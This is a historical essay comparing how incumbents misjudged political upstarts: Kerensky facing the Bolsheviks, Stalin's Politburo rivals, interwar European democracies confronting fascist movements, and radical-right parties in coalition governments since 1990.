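Nicholas II lost his throne when regiments of the Petrograd garrison joined the crowds in the streets. Two bodies then claimed authority in the capital. Politicians from the old parliament formed the Provisional Government, which ran the ministries and kept Russia in the war against Germany. Workers and soldiers elected the Petrograd Soviet, a council led mostly by two moderate socialist parties, the Mensheviks and the Socialist Revolutionaries. Lenin's Bolsheviks were a minority in the Soviet and the only major party set on overthrowing the government.

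The historian Alexander Rabinowitch describes the government's weakness in *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power*. The garrison had some 215,000 to 300,000 men, most of them poorly trained wartime recruits who dreaded the front. The government promised not to disarm or remove the units that had joined the revolution. The Soviet told soldiers to elect committees, put the committees in charge of the weapons, and said its own orders overrode the government's. When soldiers demonstrated against the government's foreign policy in April, they ignored General Lavr Kornilov's order to return to barracks and went back only when the Soviet told them to. From then on the government's safety depended on the moderates keeping control of the Soviet.

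Vladimir Nabokov, the novelist's father, who ran the Provisional Government's chancellery, recalled ministers' "deep illusion" that Lenin could win no followers because the Germans had "imported" him. Many socialists were not looking for an enemy on the left. In the enthusiasm of 1917, as an essay in The New York Review of Books points out, a Bolshevik seemed to be a fellow socialist who talked violently.

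On 3 July the First Machine Gun Regiment, which had new orders to send men and weapons to the front, started an uprising. Bolsheviks in the regiment helped to organise it, but Lenin thought it premature, and the party's Central Committee agreed to lead it only late and reluctantly. At its height hardly any troops would defend the government. Then the neutral regiments heard that loyal troops were coming from the front and that Lenin was allegedly a German agent, and they sided with the government. The justice minister had released the evidence about Lenin and Germany without the agreement of the socialist parties in the government, according to the Presidential Library's *The Second Crisis of the Provisional Government*, and he resigned on 7 July. Lenin's journey through Germany discredited him, as the ministers had expected, but the soldiers' anger soon passed.

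Alexander Kerensky, the war minister, now became prime minister. He clearly took the Bolsheviks seriously, but he could not, or did not, finish the action he began against them. On 11 July he approved a plan to disband six regiments and rid the garrison of 100,000 unreliable men, adding a note that he wanted it carried out forcefully. His subordinates carried out only part of the plan, because field commanders did not want these men as replacements. The government did not publish its investigators' evidence and never tried any of the Bolsheviks it had arrested. The top leaders of the party's Military Organisation, which worked among the soldiers, escaped arrest, and their banned newspaper soon reappeared under another title.

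Kerensky had made Kornilov commander-in-chief, and the two men negotiated about restoring the death penalty and curbing the soldiers' committees. At the end of August Kerensky decided that Kornilov was planning a coup and dismissed him, while troops under Kornilov's orders moved on Petrograd. To defend themselves, the government and the Soviet freed imprisoned Bolsheviks and let Bolshevik supporters in the garrison and factories have arms. Kornilov's advance collapsed within days.

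The government knew that arming the Bolsheviks was risky, but did it in a hurry because it feared Kornilov more. Arming them may also have mattered less than people often suppose. Rabinowitch finds that the party had already made up many of its July losses. Kornilov's attempt did more damage by destroying the soldiers' remaining loyalty to Kerensky, whom they now suspected of conspiring with the generals against them. Leon Trotsky, who directed the seizure of power, dates the change in much the same way in *The History of the Russian Revolution*. He says that the moderates dominated the garrison all through August, when a rising might have ended in "cruel defeat", and lost their following there only after the generals' revolt.

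### The troops Kerensky counted on

By October, people throughout Petrograd expected a Bolshevik rising. Nabokov recalled in a memoir written in the Crimea in 1918 that he asked Kerensky, four or five days before it began, whether he expected one. Kerensky answered that he would gladly pray for a rising, because he had more troops than he needed and would crush it completely. The British ambassador, George Buchanan, wrote in *My Mission to Russia* (1923) that Kerensky had told him more than once that he wished the Bolsheviks would rise so that he could put them down.

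Two witnesses with separate access to Kerensky remembered nearly the same remark, and Kerensky's own account makes it believable, although both men wrote after he had lost. Nabokov also did not admire him, and wrote that his speeches at a conference in Moscow that August had repelled people who were hearing him for the first time.

In *The Catastrophe*, Kerensky (1927) describes accepting one false assurance after another. At about one in the morning on 25 October, he had "not the slightest doubt" that three regiments of Don Cossacks would fight for him, because their delegates had just promised it. The Cossacks' council declared them neutral that same night. Kerensky also complains that Colonel Polkovnikov, the commander of the Petrograd Military District, had been giving him baseless reports about the mood of the troops for ten to twelve days. Their conversation took place during that period,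 so Kerensky probably believed what he told Nabokov.

| What Kerensky counted on | What he got, by his own account |
|---|---|
| Three Don Cossack regiments in Petrograd | They stayed in barracks, saying for hours that they were about to saddle their horses |
| The Socialist Revolutionaries' volunteer fighters | Party leaders were busy negotiating and did not send orders in time |
| Armoured cars at the Winter Palace, the seat of government | Some of the crews had disappeared by morning |
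| Troops from the Northern Front | Its commander, General Cheremisov, cancelled their orders; Kerensky set out on 26 October with 500 or 600 Cossacks and a few guns |
| Infantry, due on 27 October | An armoured train arrived on the 28th; hostile officers and railway workers delayed the infantry |

Kerensky had left the capital by car on the morning of the 25th to look for these reinforcements. Nabokov found the ministers in the Winter Palace that day, where some insisted that they only had to hold on for another 48 hours. The Bolsheviks arrested the ministers during the night. Kerensky's few hundred Cossacks took the town of Gatchina almost without firing a shot, since nobody in Petrograd knew how few they were. On 30 October sailors and armed workers stopped the Cossacks at Pulkovo, just outside the capital, and Kerensky fled soon afterwards to avoid being handed over.

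Writing in exile, Kerensky found it convenient to blame Colonel Polkovnikov for not telling him the truth about the garrison. He could have learned it without Polkovnikov, because the Bolsheviks took over the garrison almost in public. They worked through the Military Revolutionary Committee, an organ of the Soviet, where they now had a majority. On 21 October the committee demanded the right to approve all orders to the troops. When Polkovnikov refused, nearly the whole garrison agreed to treat any order without the committee's signature as invalid. Even the Cossacks and the regiments brought from the front in July had either declared themselves neutral or sided with the Soviet. Kerensky's main mistake was therefore to overestimate his control over his own forces.

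Other opponents of the Bolsheviks misjudged their capability. Kerensky says that the groups behind Kornilov decided not to help the government because they expected the Bolsheviks to overthrow it and "sound elements" to then get rid of the Bolsheviks in three or four weeks. At midnight on October 24, the Menshevik leader Fyodor Dan told Kerensky that he was exaggerating the danger and that the Bolsheviks were ready to submit to the majority in the Soviet. Armed workers were occupying government buildings while Dan spoke. Kerensky was retaliating against both groups in his account, but if it is fair, each left the fighting to somebody else, which is a form of free riding (leaving others to do something that benefits everyone).

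### Whether a better judge would have survived

Historians who think the Bolsheviks had little support tend to blame the government for being soft or careless. In Jacobin's *How the Bolsheviks Won* (2017), Rabinowitch describes this view and the Soviet picture of a popular rising brilliantly directed by Lenin, and says his research led him away from both. His work on the garrison shows that the party had a large and growing following. In the autumn, even the units that had done most to put down the July rising passed Bolshevik resolutions calling for power to go to the soviets. Most of these soldiers wanted peace, trusted the Soviet and feared another Kornilov, but did not want an exclusively Bolshevik government.

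On this reading, Kerensky lost because he had almost no soldiers, and he would not have had more if he had judged the Bolsheviks more accurately. Rabinowitch doubts that the Bolsheviks could have defeated even a few well-armed, disciplined units.

Kerensky also had some reason to doubt that the Bolsheviks were ready, because many of their own organisers doubted it. At a meeting of the party's Petersburg Committee on 15 October, only eight of the nineteen district representatives thought the masses were ready to fight at once. Six found the mood unclear, and five said the masses had no wish to rise. Vladimir Nevsky of the Military Organisation said that technical preparations had not begun. In September Lenin, hiding in Finland, had written letters demanding an immediate insurrection, and the Central Committee had considered burning them. According to Stalin, Lenin later admitted that a rising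 at that time would have been a mistake.

Badcock (1997), in *An analysis of the inability of the provisional government*, also thinks historians have judged Kerensky too harshly. She argues that nobody could have quickly solved the bread shortage or the land question, and that the Bolsheviks' promise of bread was false. But she blames the government for failing to see how badly Russia needed peace. This was probably its most important misjudgment, and it concerned the war more than the Bolsheviks. The soldiers' fear of the front had started the July rising, and the Bolsheviks were the only major party that had never supported the war.

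Rabinowitch's evidence therefore suggests that Kerensky failed mainly because he lacked the means to stop the Bolsheviks, but his overconfidence still did harm. On 5 October he ordered preparations to send garrison troops to the front, using the German advance as an excuse to get rid of the unruly ones. Bolshevik organisers were reporting that the workers would fight back if attacked but would not attack first. The order gave the Bolsheviks the threat they needed, and they presented each step towards taking power as a defence of the Soviet. Early on 24 October Kerensky closed two Bolshevik newspapers, which started the open fighting. A prime minister who knew how few troops would obey him might have delayed that fight or tried to make peace with Germany first.

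### Germany lets Lenin through

Lenin was living in Zurich when the Tsar fell, and he could not expect the Allies, who needed Russia in the war, to help him home. He and about thirty others left Switzerland on 9 April 1917, by the Western calendar, on a train that the German government allowed to cross its territory. Kerensky later wrote that Germany "sent us Lenin" for the sake of victory, believing that everything was permissible in war. That is a fair account of Germany's motive, although the exiles had asked for passage themselves and Lenin had no interest in a German victory.

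German Foreign Ministry documents, which Z. A. B. Zeman published in 1958 as *Germany and the Revolution in Russia*, make Germany's aims fairly clear. On 2 April 1917 Ulrich von Brockdorff-Rantzau, the German minister in Copenhagen, advised Berlin to create as much chaos in Russia as possible by secretly helping the extremists against the moderates. He thought Russia would be weak enough in about three months for the German army to break it. He recommended coming to terms with the moderates instead if Germany could not fight on until the end of the year. The government and the Supreme Command under Hindenburg and Ludendorff approved Lenin's journey.

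Chaos took longer than three months to come, but Germany eventually got more than Brockdorff-Rantzau had promised. Lenin's government agreed to an armistice in December 1917 and signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk on 3 March 1918. Russia gave up Finland, Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic provinces, with about a third of the old empire's people and most of its coal. Germany moved some forty divisions to the west for its offensive that spring, but kept about a million men in the east to hold what it had won.

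It is uncertain how much of this Germany owed to the train. The American sociologist E. A. Ross argued in *The Russian Bolshevik Revolution* that events would have taken much the same course if the train had been lost with everyone on it. The garrison's hatred of the front, which did not depend on Lenin, supports his view. But Lenin turned a hesitant party against the Provisional Government in April, pushed it towards insurrection in the autumn, and made his colleagues accept the German terms in early 1918 by threatening to resign. Without him Russia would probably still have left the war, but perhaps later and on better terms.

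Germany's leaders do not seem to have expected a lasting Bolshevik state. On 3 December 1917 the foreign secretary, Richard von Kühlmann, wrote that German money had enabled the Bolsheviks to build up their newspaper and widen their following. He added that they might not stay in power long, so Germany should get an armistice, and if possible a peace, while it could. In August 1918 his successor, Paul von Hintze, told generals who wanted to overthrow Lenin that the Bolsheviks were paralysing Russia better than any other party would, and at no cost to Germany.

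The Soviet embassy in Berlin later paid for revolutionary propaganda in Germany, until the German government expelled its staff in early November 1918, days before the monarchy fell. Defeat in the west and hunger at home did far more than Soviet money to bring down the Kaiser. Lenin's government then cancelled the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, and in 1923 Moscow planned a Communist revolution in Germany, which ended in a brief and bloody rising in Hamburg. But from the early 1920s the Soviet state also helped the German army to train secretly with weapons that the Treaty of Versailles had banned.

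Ludendorff wrote in his 1919 war memoirs that Lenin's journey was justified on military grounds, but that the government should have made sure Germany did not share Russia's fall. His own command had approved the journey, so he was blaming the civilians for a decision he had taken part in. Still, his distinction is reasonable. Germany's leaders knew Lenin was dangerous and let him through to use him against Russia, a gamble that achieved its immediate aim. They gave much less thought to what they would do if he stayed in power, and in that respect they misjudged his capability. But they are a poor example of incumbents who lost power to an upstart they had let in, because they lost theirs mainly to the Allied armies.

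### Stalin's colleagues

Stalin was a less obvious upstart than Lenin or Hitler. He joined the Politburo, the party's highest committee, in 1919 and became general secretary in April 1922. But he was far less famous than Trotsky, who had built the Red Army, or Grigory Zinoviev, who ran Petrograd and the Communist International. Lev Kamenev, Zinoviev's closest ally, often chaired meetings when Lenin was absent.

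Lenin fell seriously ill in 1922. In notes dated 24 December, he called Stalin and Trotsky the two outstanding leaders of the Central Committee and feared a split between them. He wrote that Stalin had gathered enormous power and might not always use it carefully enough. On 4 January 1923 he added that Stalin was too rude to be general secretary, and suggested that the comrades find a way to replace him with someone more tolerant and loyal. In *Stalin: Paradoxes of Power* (2014), the historian Stephen Kotkin questions whether Lenin really dictated these notes, but Stalin's colleagues treated them as genuine.

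Zinoviev had formed a ruling group of three with Kamenev and Stalin to keep Trotsky out. On 30 July 1923, before the struggle for power was decided, he complained in a private letter to Kamenev that the three no longer existed in practice, only Stalin's dictatorship. He wrote that Lenin had been right a thousand times over. He thought the party might have to pass through a period of Stalin's personal rule but expected it to be short.

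That summer Zinoviev, Nikolai Bukharin and others discussed how to restrain Stalin. In September the party added Zinoviev and Trotsky to the Orgburo, the committee that handled appointments, and made Bukharin a candidate member. This was a check of sorts on Stalin, but Zinoviev told a party congress two years later that he had attended meetings only once or twice and that, as far as he knew, Trotsky and Bukharin had never gone.

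By May 1924 Lenin was dead, and Trotsky had spent the winter attacking the leadership for suppressing debate. Lenin's widow, Nadezhda Krupskaya, handed over the notes before that month's party congress. According to Boris Bazhanov, a secretary to Stalin who later fled abroad, Kamenev read them to a meeting of senior members, and Zinoviev declared that Lenin's fears about Stalin had happily proved groundless. Trotsky said nothing, and the meeting kept Stalin as general secretary. The leaders had the notes read privately to the congress delegations but did not publish them.

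Bazhanov published his account after his escape and clearly enjoyed embarrassing his old masters, but Stalin certainly kept his post. In 1927 Stalin boasted that he had offered to resign and that everyone, including Trotsky, Kamenev and Zinoviev, had obliged him to stay. Zinoviev and Kamenev also had little reason to want Lenin's notes published, because the notes mentioned that both men had opposed the October rising.

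Zinoviev and Kamenev protected Stalin mainly because they feared Trotsky more. Trotsky was still commissar for war, and Bolsheviks who had studied the French Revolution expected a general to end theirs. Removing Stalin would have broken the majority against Trotsky. Zinoviev had seen what Stalin was like, so he seems to have taken the risk knowingly, but he and Kamenev also believed, mistakenly, that they could deal with Stalin afterwards. Within months they wanted to expel Trotsky from the party. Stalin opposed this, which made him look like the moderate of the three.

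Trotsky is the best example of a rival who misjudged Stalin's ability. In *My Life* (1930), he recalled that his former deputy Efraim Sklyansky asked him in 1925 what Stalin was really like, and he replied that Stalin was the outstanding mediocrity of the party. A defeated politician would not normally invent a remark that makes his judgment look so poor, but Trotsky still believed it in exile and used it to argue that the bureaucracy had created Stalin.

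The other famous insult, that Stalin was a "grey blur", comes from Nikolai Sukhanov's memoir of 1917, published in the early 1920s, before Stalin had defeated his rivals. Sukhanov, a Menshevik, was never one of those rivals. He was describing the impression Stalin made on the Soviet's executive committee in the spring of 1917. He did recognize Stalin's later power, though not the ability behind it. People who quote him usually leave out that he also called Stalin one of the few men who held the fate of the state in their hands, and declined to explain why.

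Kotkin thinks Stalin's ability was visible early. In the summer of 1917, with Lenin in hiding and Trotsky in prison, Stalin gave the main political reports at the party congress. Lenin repeatedly gave him difficult jobs. When a delegate complained at the 1922 congress that Stalin held too many posts, Lenin asked who else could do the work. Kotkin portrays Stalin as a hard-working organiser with strong political convictions, whom other Bolsheviks dismissed partly because he lacked their polish and foreign languages.

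This is persuasive about Lenin, whose notes express alarm at how much power Stalin had but don't question his talent. It makes Trotsky's judgment look worse, because he had seen the same evidence. But by 1923 or 1924 Stalin had given his colleagues more proof that he was an able assistant than that he could defeat them.

Zinoviev and Kamenev turned against Stalin in 1925. At the congress that December, Kamenev said that Stalin could not unite the party's leadership, and their side lost by 559 votes to 65. They then joined Trotsky, whom they had spent two years denouncing. Trotsky remembered Kamenev telling him that the party would find its true Central Committee as soon as Trotsky and Zinoviev appeared on the same platform. So after years of working beside Stalin, Kamenev still thought it would be easy to remove him. By the end of 1927 the party had expelled all three, and in February 1929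 Stalin deported Trotsky to Turkey.

Bukharin had helped Stalin defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev, but he broke with Stalin in 1928, when Stalin began to take grain from the peasants by force. On 11 July he secretly visited Kamenev, who took notes of the conversation. Bukharin compared Stalin to Genghis Khan and called him an intriguer who changed his theories to suit whomever he wanted to get rid of. He said he would now rather have Zinoviev and Kamenev in the Politburo than Stalin. Kamenev no longer had a Politburo vote with which to support him, and Bukharin lost his own seat in November 1929.

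## When containment worked and when it failed

The German conservatives and Stalin's colleagues all lost. Working out which of their choices mattered requires comparing them with incumbents who faced a similar threat, responded differently and kept control. Interwar Europe had several, because many of its democracies faced parties that wanted to abolish them.

In *Defending Democracy*, the political scientist Giovanni Capoccia measured the threat from extremist parties by the largest share of lower-house seats they held at any point from 1919 to 1939. He counted fascist, communist and secessionist parties as extremist. Among the democracies that survived, this share reached about a third in Czechoslovakia and Finland and slightly under a quarter in Belgium. He compared these three countries with Italy and Germany, where democracy fell.

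His explanation centres on "border parties", the moderate parties next to the extremists on the political spectrum, which lose the most voters to them. A border party can stay with the centre or seek an alliance with the extremists to win back voters or gain a larger share of power. If it stays, the government keeps its majority and can act against the extremists; otherwise the government becomes too weak to do much. A head of state can influence the outcome in either direction. In Italy and Germany, large parts of the border parties chose the alliance, mainly because they wrongly believed they would lead it.

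Both the democracies that survived and those that failed had special laws against extremists. Czechoslovakia and Finland, which survived, had the most elaborate ones. Germany had plenty too, but it lacked a stable democratic majority to enforce them.

### France, 1848–1851

The same kind of alliance had already failed in France. After the revolution of February 1848, the new republic gave all adult men the vote and let them elect a president. The conservative leaders, soon known as the party of order, included Adolphe Thiers, a former prime minister. They had no candidate who could win, so they backed Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, a nephew of Napoleon I who had attempted two small and ridiculous coups. Writers often quote Thiers as calling him a cretin whom the conservatives would lead. Bonaparte won about 5.4 million of the 7.4 million votes that December.

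Thiers probably did not decide the result. Bonaparte had won by-elections in five departments in September, and the runner-up in December got fewer than 1.5 million votes. The conservatives made their more serious mistakes later, when they had a large majority in the Assembly and a constitution designed to restrain the president. He could not serve consecutive terms or dissolve the Assembly, and changing these rules took three-quarters of the deputies' votes. But he appointed the ministers, the prefects and the army's commanders.

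In October 1849 Bonaparte dismissed a ministry that had the Assembly's support and installed one that depended on him. The conservatives grumbled but kept working with him because both sides wanted to suppress the left. In May 1850 they took the vote away from about three million men, which later let Bonaparte pose as the defender of universal suffrage. In January 1851 he dismissed General Nicolas Changarnier, who commanded the troops in Paris and whom the monarchists expected to protect them. Thiers warned that the Empire was as good as made. The Assembly brought down the ministers but could not get Changarnier reinstated.

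In November 1851 some conservative deputies proposed to confirm the Assembly's right to call out troops in its own defence. Most of the left feared a monarchist coup more than one by Bonaparte and voted against the proposal, which lost by about 400 votes to 300. The republican Michel de Bourges assured the deputies that an invisible sentinel, the people, was guarding them. On 2 December soldiers occupied the Assembly and police arrested Thiers at home. About 200 deputies met elsewhere and voted to depose Bonaparte as president before soldiers arrested them too. A year later Bonaparte became emperor.

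### Italy, 1921–1925

Giovanni Giolitti, who had dominated Italian politics before the First World War, was prime minister again in 1921 and wanted to weaken the Socialists and the Catholic People's Party. For the election of 15 May he put Benito Mussolini's Fascists, who had no seats, on joint lists with the Liberals and other government supporters. He expected them to calm down once they were in parliament. The Fascists won 35 of the 535 seats, while the Socialists lost only about thirty and remained the largest party. The Fascist deputies promptly went into opposition, and Giolitti resigned in June.

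Outside parliament the Fascists were far stronger. Their armed squads burned down union offices and drove Socialist councils out of one town after another, and many policemen and army officers helped them or did nothing to stop them. By the autumn of 1922 several former prime ministers, including Giolitti, were negotiating with Mussolini about bringing him into a cabinet that each of them hoped to lead.

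On 27 October Fascists began seizing public buildings in the provinces and gathering outside Rome. Early the next morning Luigi Facta's cabinet decided on martial law, but King Victor Emmanuel III refused to sign the decree. Rome's garrison of about 28,000 men could almost certainly have stopped the wet and badly armed columns outside the city. The king may have doubted that the army would obey. General Armando Diaz reportedly told him that it would do its duty but that it would be better not to test it. The king may also have distrusted Facta, or feared that his cousin, the Duke of Aosta, would replace him. He left no reliable account from the time, so nobody can say which reason mattered most.

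The king then appointed Mussolini prime minister. Non-Fascists held a reassuring majority in the cabinet, as non-Nazis did in Germany ten years later. Only three ministers besides Mussolini were Fascists, and Diaz took the war ministry. But Mussolini kept the interior ministry, which controlled the police. In November the Chamber voted confidence in him by 306 to 116 and then gave him emergency powers for a year. In January 1923 he turned the squads into a state militia under his own command.

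The Liberals kept helping Mussolini. In 1923 Giolitti supported an electoral law that gave two-thirds of the seats to whichever list came first with at least a quarter of the votes. In April 1924 two former prime ministers, Antonio Salandra and Vittorio Emanuele Orlando, stood on Mussolini's list. Together with an allied list, it won 374 seats.

In June 1924 Fascists murdered Giacomo Matteotti, a Socialist deputy who had denounced the violence of the election. Most of the opposition walked out of the Chamber and waited for the king to dismiss Mussolini, who was badly shaken, but the king did nothing. Giolitti turned against the government in November, when his vote no longer mattered. On 3 January 1925 Mussolini told the Chamber that he took responsibility for everything that had happened, and within two years he had banned all other parties. The king had the power to dismiss him for more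 than twenty years but used it only in July 1943, after the Allies had landed in Sicily, when he also had him arrested.

### Finland, Belgium and Czechoslovakia

Finland's conservatives started out much like Italy's. The Lapua movement, which began in late 1929, attacked Communists, kidnapped opponents and dumped some of them at the Soviet border. Much of the establishment approved. In July 1930, as more than 12,000 Lapua supporters marched into Helsinki, the president appointed Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, a conservative the movement trusted, as prime minister. Parliament passed the laws the movement demanded and drove the Communists out of public life. In early 1931 Svinhufvud won the presidency with Lapua's support, by 151 electoral votes to 149.

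By then the alliance was breaking down. Lapua men had kidnapped a former president, K. J. Ståhlberg, in October 1930, and the moderate parties could no longer excuse the violence by pointing to the Communists, who were gone. In Capoccia's account, the Agrarians, the main party of the centre, abandoned the movement from early 1931. On 27 February 1932, about 400 armed members of the Civil Guards, a volunteer militia, broke up a Social Democratic meeting at Mäntsälä, north of Helsinki. The national movement joined them and demanded a new government.

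Lapua had forced through emergency powers, and Svinhufvud used them against the movement. The army's commander, Aarne Sihvo, stood by him despite strong pressure from other officers. Svinhufvud told the rebels by radio to go home, and after a week they gave up without a battle. He then outlawed Lapua.

Svinhufvud had seen Lapua's strength clearly when he took it on, but he immediately made the mistake of trying to gather its supporters into a new, law-abiding movement under his influence. Less than a month after the movement's founding convention in April 1932, his men had lost control of it to people who wanted a party on Nazi lines. This party, the Patriotic People's Movement, never won more than 14 of parliament's 200 seats.

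In Belgium, Léon Degrelle's Rexist party grew out of the Catholic movement and campaigned against corrupt politicians. On 24 May 1936, a few months after its founding, it won 21 of 202 seats, taking nearly all of them from the Catholic Party, which fell from 79 to 61. Flemish nationalists and Communists won another 25. Part of the Catholic Party wanted to join Rex in a right-wing bloc, but the leadership had broken off all contact with Rex before the election and stayed allied with the Liberals and Socialists. When the three parties could not agree on a cabinet, King Leopold III summoned their faction leaders and asked them to accept one. Two days later they formed a government under Paul van Zeeland, a former central banker untouched by scandal.

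Van Zeeland banned a Rexist march on Brussels in October and kept Degrelle off state radio. Degrelle, who was copying Hitler's method of winning one election after another, made a Rexist deputy and all his substitutes resign to force a by-election in the capital. Van Zeeland himself stood against him, the Communists put up no candidate, and Cardinal van Roey told Catholics that Rex was a danger to the country. On 11 April 1937 van Zeeland won about 76% of the vote to Degrelle's 19%. Rex kept only four seats in the 1939 election.

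Czechoslovakia, the third survivor, fits least well with the idea that misjudgment explains who loses. In 1933 the government banned two German nationalist parties, and most of their members joined a new one under Konrad Henlein, which secretly worked with Berlin. The right wing of the Agrarians, the country's largest party, planned to let Henlein have 15 or 20 seats and use them to push the Socialists out of government. President Tomáš Masaryk decided against banning the party before the 1935 election because he thought sitting in parliament would moderate it. Henlein's party won 44 of 300 seats, one fewer than the Agrarians.

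So both Masaryk and the Agrarians made Giolitti's mistake. But another Agrarian, Milan Hodža, became prime minister and sided with Masaryk and his successor, Edvard Beneš, against his own party's right wing. Their government took broad emergency powers, built fortifications on the German border, and offered the German minority more jobs and public money. Capoccia judges that this contained Henlein until September 1938, when Britain, France and Italy agreed at Munich to let Hitler take the border regions.

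### Romania, 1940–1941

Romania's Iron Guard, a violent fascist movement, won 66 seats in the December 1937 election. King Carol II then made himself dictator, and his police killed the Guard's leader. After losing large territories in the summer of 1940, Carol handed power to General Ion Antonescu and abdicated. Antonescu had the army but no party, and the older parties would not join him. On 14 September he formed a government with the Guard. Its new leader, Horia Sima, became deputy prime minister, and General Constantin Petrovicescu, a secret member, became interior minister. The Guard got much more than the Nazis had in January 1933, though Antonescu kept the top post and the army.

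Guard members used the police to rob and torture Jews and to settle old scores. On the night of 26 November they murdered 64 political prisoners at Jilava, near Bucharest, and the next day they killed the historian and former prime minister Nicolae Iorga. Antonescu protested but left the Guard in office for almost two more months. He acted only after a meeting with Hitler on 14 January 1941 left him confident of German support. He dismissed Petrovicescu on 20 January, the Guard rebelled the next day, and the army defeated it by the 23rd. During the rebellion the Guard killed 125 Jews in Bucharest. The army detained about 9,000 people, while the SS helped Sima escape to Germany.

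An incumbent can understand an upstart and defeat it without making the country better off. Antonescu contained the Iron Guard completely, then ruled as a military dictator until 1944. An international commission led by Elie Wiesel later concluded that between 280,000 and 380,000 Jews were killed or died in Romania and the territories it controlled during the war, most of them after the Guard had fallen.

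Dictators of this sort were common. Capoccia, in *Defence of democracy against the extreme right in inter-war Europe*, sorts 22 European regimes that were more or less democratic around 1920. Extremist parties took over from below in two, Italy and Germany. Governments, kings or officers ended democracy from above in ten others, including Romania under Carol, in some cases to stop extremists from winning. Konstantin Päts, for example, arrested the leaders of Estonia's radical veterans' movement in March 1934, shortly before an election it seemed likely to win, and then ruled without parliament for years.

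### What separated the outcomes

| Case | Upstart's votes or seats | Who held the army and police | Incumbents' response when first defied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1848–51 | 5.4 of 7.4 million votes | The president appointed commanders and prefects; a conservative general held Paris until January 1851 | Grumbled when he replaced the ministry, then worked with him | Dictatorship, then empire |
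| Italy, 1921–25 | 35 of 535 seats, plus armed squads | The king commanded the army; Mussolini ran the police from October 1922 | The Liberals went on negotiating; the king refused martial law | Dictatorship |
| Finland, 1930–32 | No party of its own; about 5,000 rebels | A president and army chief willing to act; divided Civil Guards | Gave in during 1930; called out the army in 1932 | Movement banned |
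| Belgium, 1936–37 | 21 of 202 seats | The government | Banned a march and united behind one candidate | Four seats by 1939 |
| Czechoslovakia, 1933–38 | 44 of 300 seats | The government | Let the party stand, then armed itself and made concessions | Contained until Munich |
| Romania, 1940–41 | 66 seats in 1937; no parliament in 1940 | Antonescu held the army, the Guard much of the police | Protested at the murders, then used the army two months later | Guard crushed; military dictatorship |

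Parliamentary strength does not explain why containment worked in some cases and failed in others. Mussolini's party had under 7% of the seats when he took office, a smaller share than either Rex or Henlein's party held in 1936. A prompt response does not explain the difference either, since the Finns and Antonescu both made concessions at first. Nor does good judgment, because Masaryk and Svinhufvud were each badly wrong about a movement they hoped to tame.

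The cases divide by whether the upstart held the top office. Bonaparte, Mussolini and Hitler all held it before they destroyed the incumbents, while Degrelle, Henlein, Sima and the Lapua leaders never did. Sima's case suggests that incumbents can survive admitting an upstart to government if someone else keeps the premiership and the army. Masaryk's colleagues could correct their mistake for the same reason. Whoever holds these powers must also be willing to use them, and Victor Emmanuel wasn't. Conservatives in Finland and Belgium became willing once they no longer needed the extremists, or saw that the extremists were taking their voters.

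Six cases, or seven with Germany, are too few to prove this, though they can make it plausible. An upstart may get the top office because it is already too strong to refuse, in which case holding the office is partly a result of its strength. This seems true of Bonaparte, who won office by a landslide, and much less true of Mussolini. The threats were also less alike than the comparison requires. No Belgian government faced anything like the situation in Germany by November 1932, when the Nazis and Communists together held just over half the seats in the Reichstag and, as Capoccia accepts, no democratic coalition could have had a majority.

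Classifying cases also takes some judgment. Capoccia groups Finland's National Coalition party with the Lapua challenge, but Svinhufvud, who crushed the rebellion, belonged to that party. Outside powers also decided much of what happened. Antonescu might have lost without Hitler's approval, and a decision made abroad ended containment in Czechoslovakia.

The cases are also not independent. The successes all came after Mussolini's takeover, and most came after Hitler's. Capoccia (2026) notes in *Countering Illiberalism in Liberal Democracies* that democrats in several countries pointed to both men to persuade doubters at home. He argues that incumbents usually have many ways to stop a new extremist party early on (it is easier to ban one with 3% of the vote than one with 25%), but few people yet believe it is dangerous. By the time the party's conduct has convinced them, fewer of these measures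 will work. A disaster abroad can convince them sooner. Giolitti had no such example in 1921, so he deserves slightly more sympathy than Papen, who had seen what happened in Italy.

### Radical parties in coalitions since 1990

Recent European politics offers many more cases, though with much lower stakes. Fagerholm studied how radical parties of the right and left get into government, examining 37 of them across 207 government formations in 22 countries. Others have studied what happens once they are in government.

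The common hope is that governing will moderate radical parties or make them lose votes. *Radical Right Parties in Office* (2013) looked at six parties that joined national governments in Western Europe and found that they were no more likely to lose votes than other governing parties. Some lost heavily and others gained. *Høyrepopulistiske partier i regjering*, a Norwegian thesis covering 1990 to 2018, found that right-wing populist parties lost considerable support after governing. Both results can be true, because most parties lose votes after governing. The evidence for moderation is weaker. Data from 29 elections in 20 European countries do not clearly show that voters see populist radical parties as more moderate once they are in office.

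Austria's Freedom Party is the usual example of successful containment through coalition. It won 27% of the vote in 1999 and joined a government under the conservative Wolfgang Schüssel in 2000. By 2002 its share had fallen to 10%, and in 2005 the party split. But it recovered, and in 2024 it came first with almost 29%. The Pim Fortuyn List in the Netherlands fared worse. It entered government in 2002 with 17% of the vote, but infighting ended its time in government within three months, and by the end of 2006 it had no seats in parliament.

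In Finland, the Finns Party split in 2017, two years after joining a coalition government. Its ministers and about half its deputies stayed in government as a new, milder party, while the rest chose a harder line. At the next election the moderates lost every seat and the hardliners won 17.5% of the vote, almost the same share as the undivided party had won before. Joining the coalition moderated some of the party's politicians, but their voters did not follow them.

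A study by Sophie Suda of the University of Basel, reported by idw, found that coalitions with populist parties are often unstable, and that the populists' political style matters more to this instability than how radical they are. *Did we go too far?* (2024), a thesis on eleven countries from 1999 to 2023, found that governing with populists had no consistent effect on mainstream parties' votes.

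Bichay (2021) comes closest to testing whether holding the top office matters. When radical-right parties held the premiership, both civil liberties and the institutional limits on the executive deteriorated. When they were only junior partners, the limits on the executive held but civil liberties still suffered, so a contained party can still harm the people it dislikes. These results fit the interwar pattern, with the same caveat that parties strong enough to claim the premiership also differ from junior partners in other ways.

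Junior partners seldom go on to lead governments. According to the Martens Centre's *Explaining the Rise of the Radical Right in Europe* (2024), radical-right parties were the senior governing parties in Hungary and Italy at the time, and had been until recently in Poland. Fidesz in Hungary and Law and Justice in Poland had each led a government before, so neither needed an established party to bring it into government.

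Italy is closer to the older cases. In 1994 Silvio Berlusconi brought a party descended from Mussolini's followers into government, and in 2019 he was still boasting that he had made it respectable. Its successor, the Brothers of Italy, won 4% of the vote in 2018. It then stayed out of a broad coalition that Berlusconi's party joined, and won 26% in 2022. Berlusconi's party became a junior partner in the government of Giorgia Meloni, his former youth minister. Berlusconi had lost control of the Italian right, but he kept his seat in parliament and his television stations.

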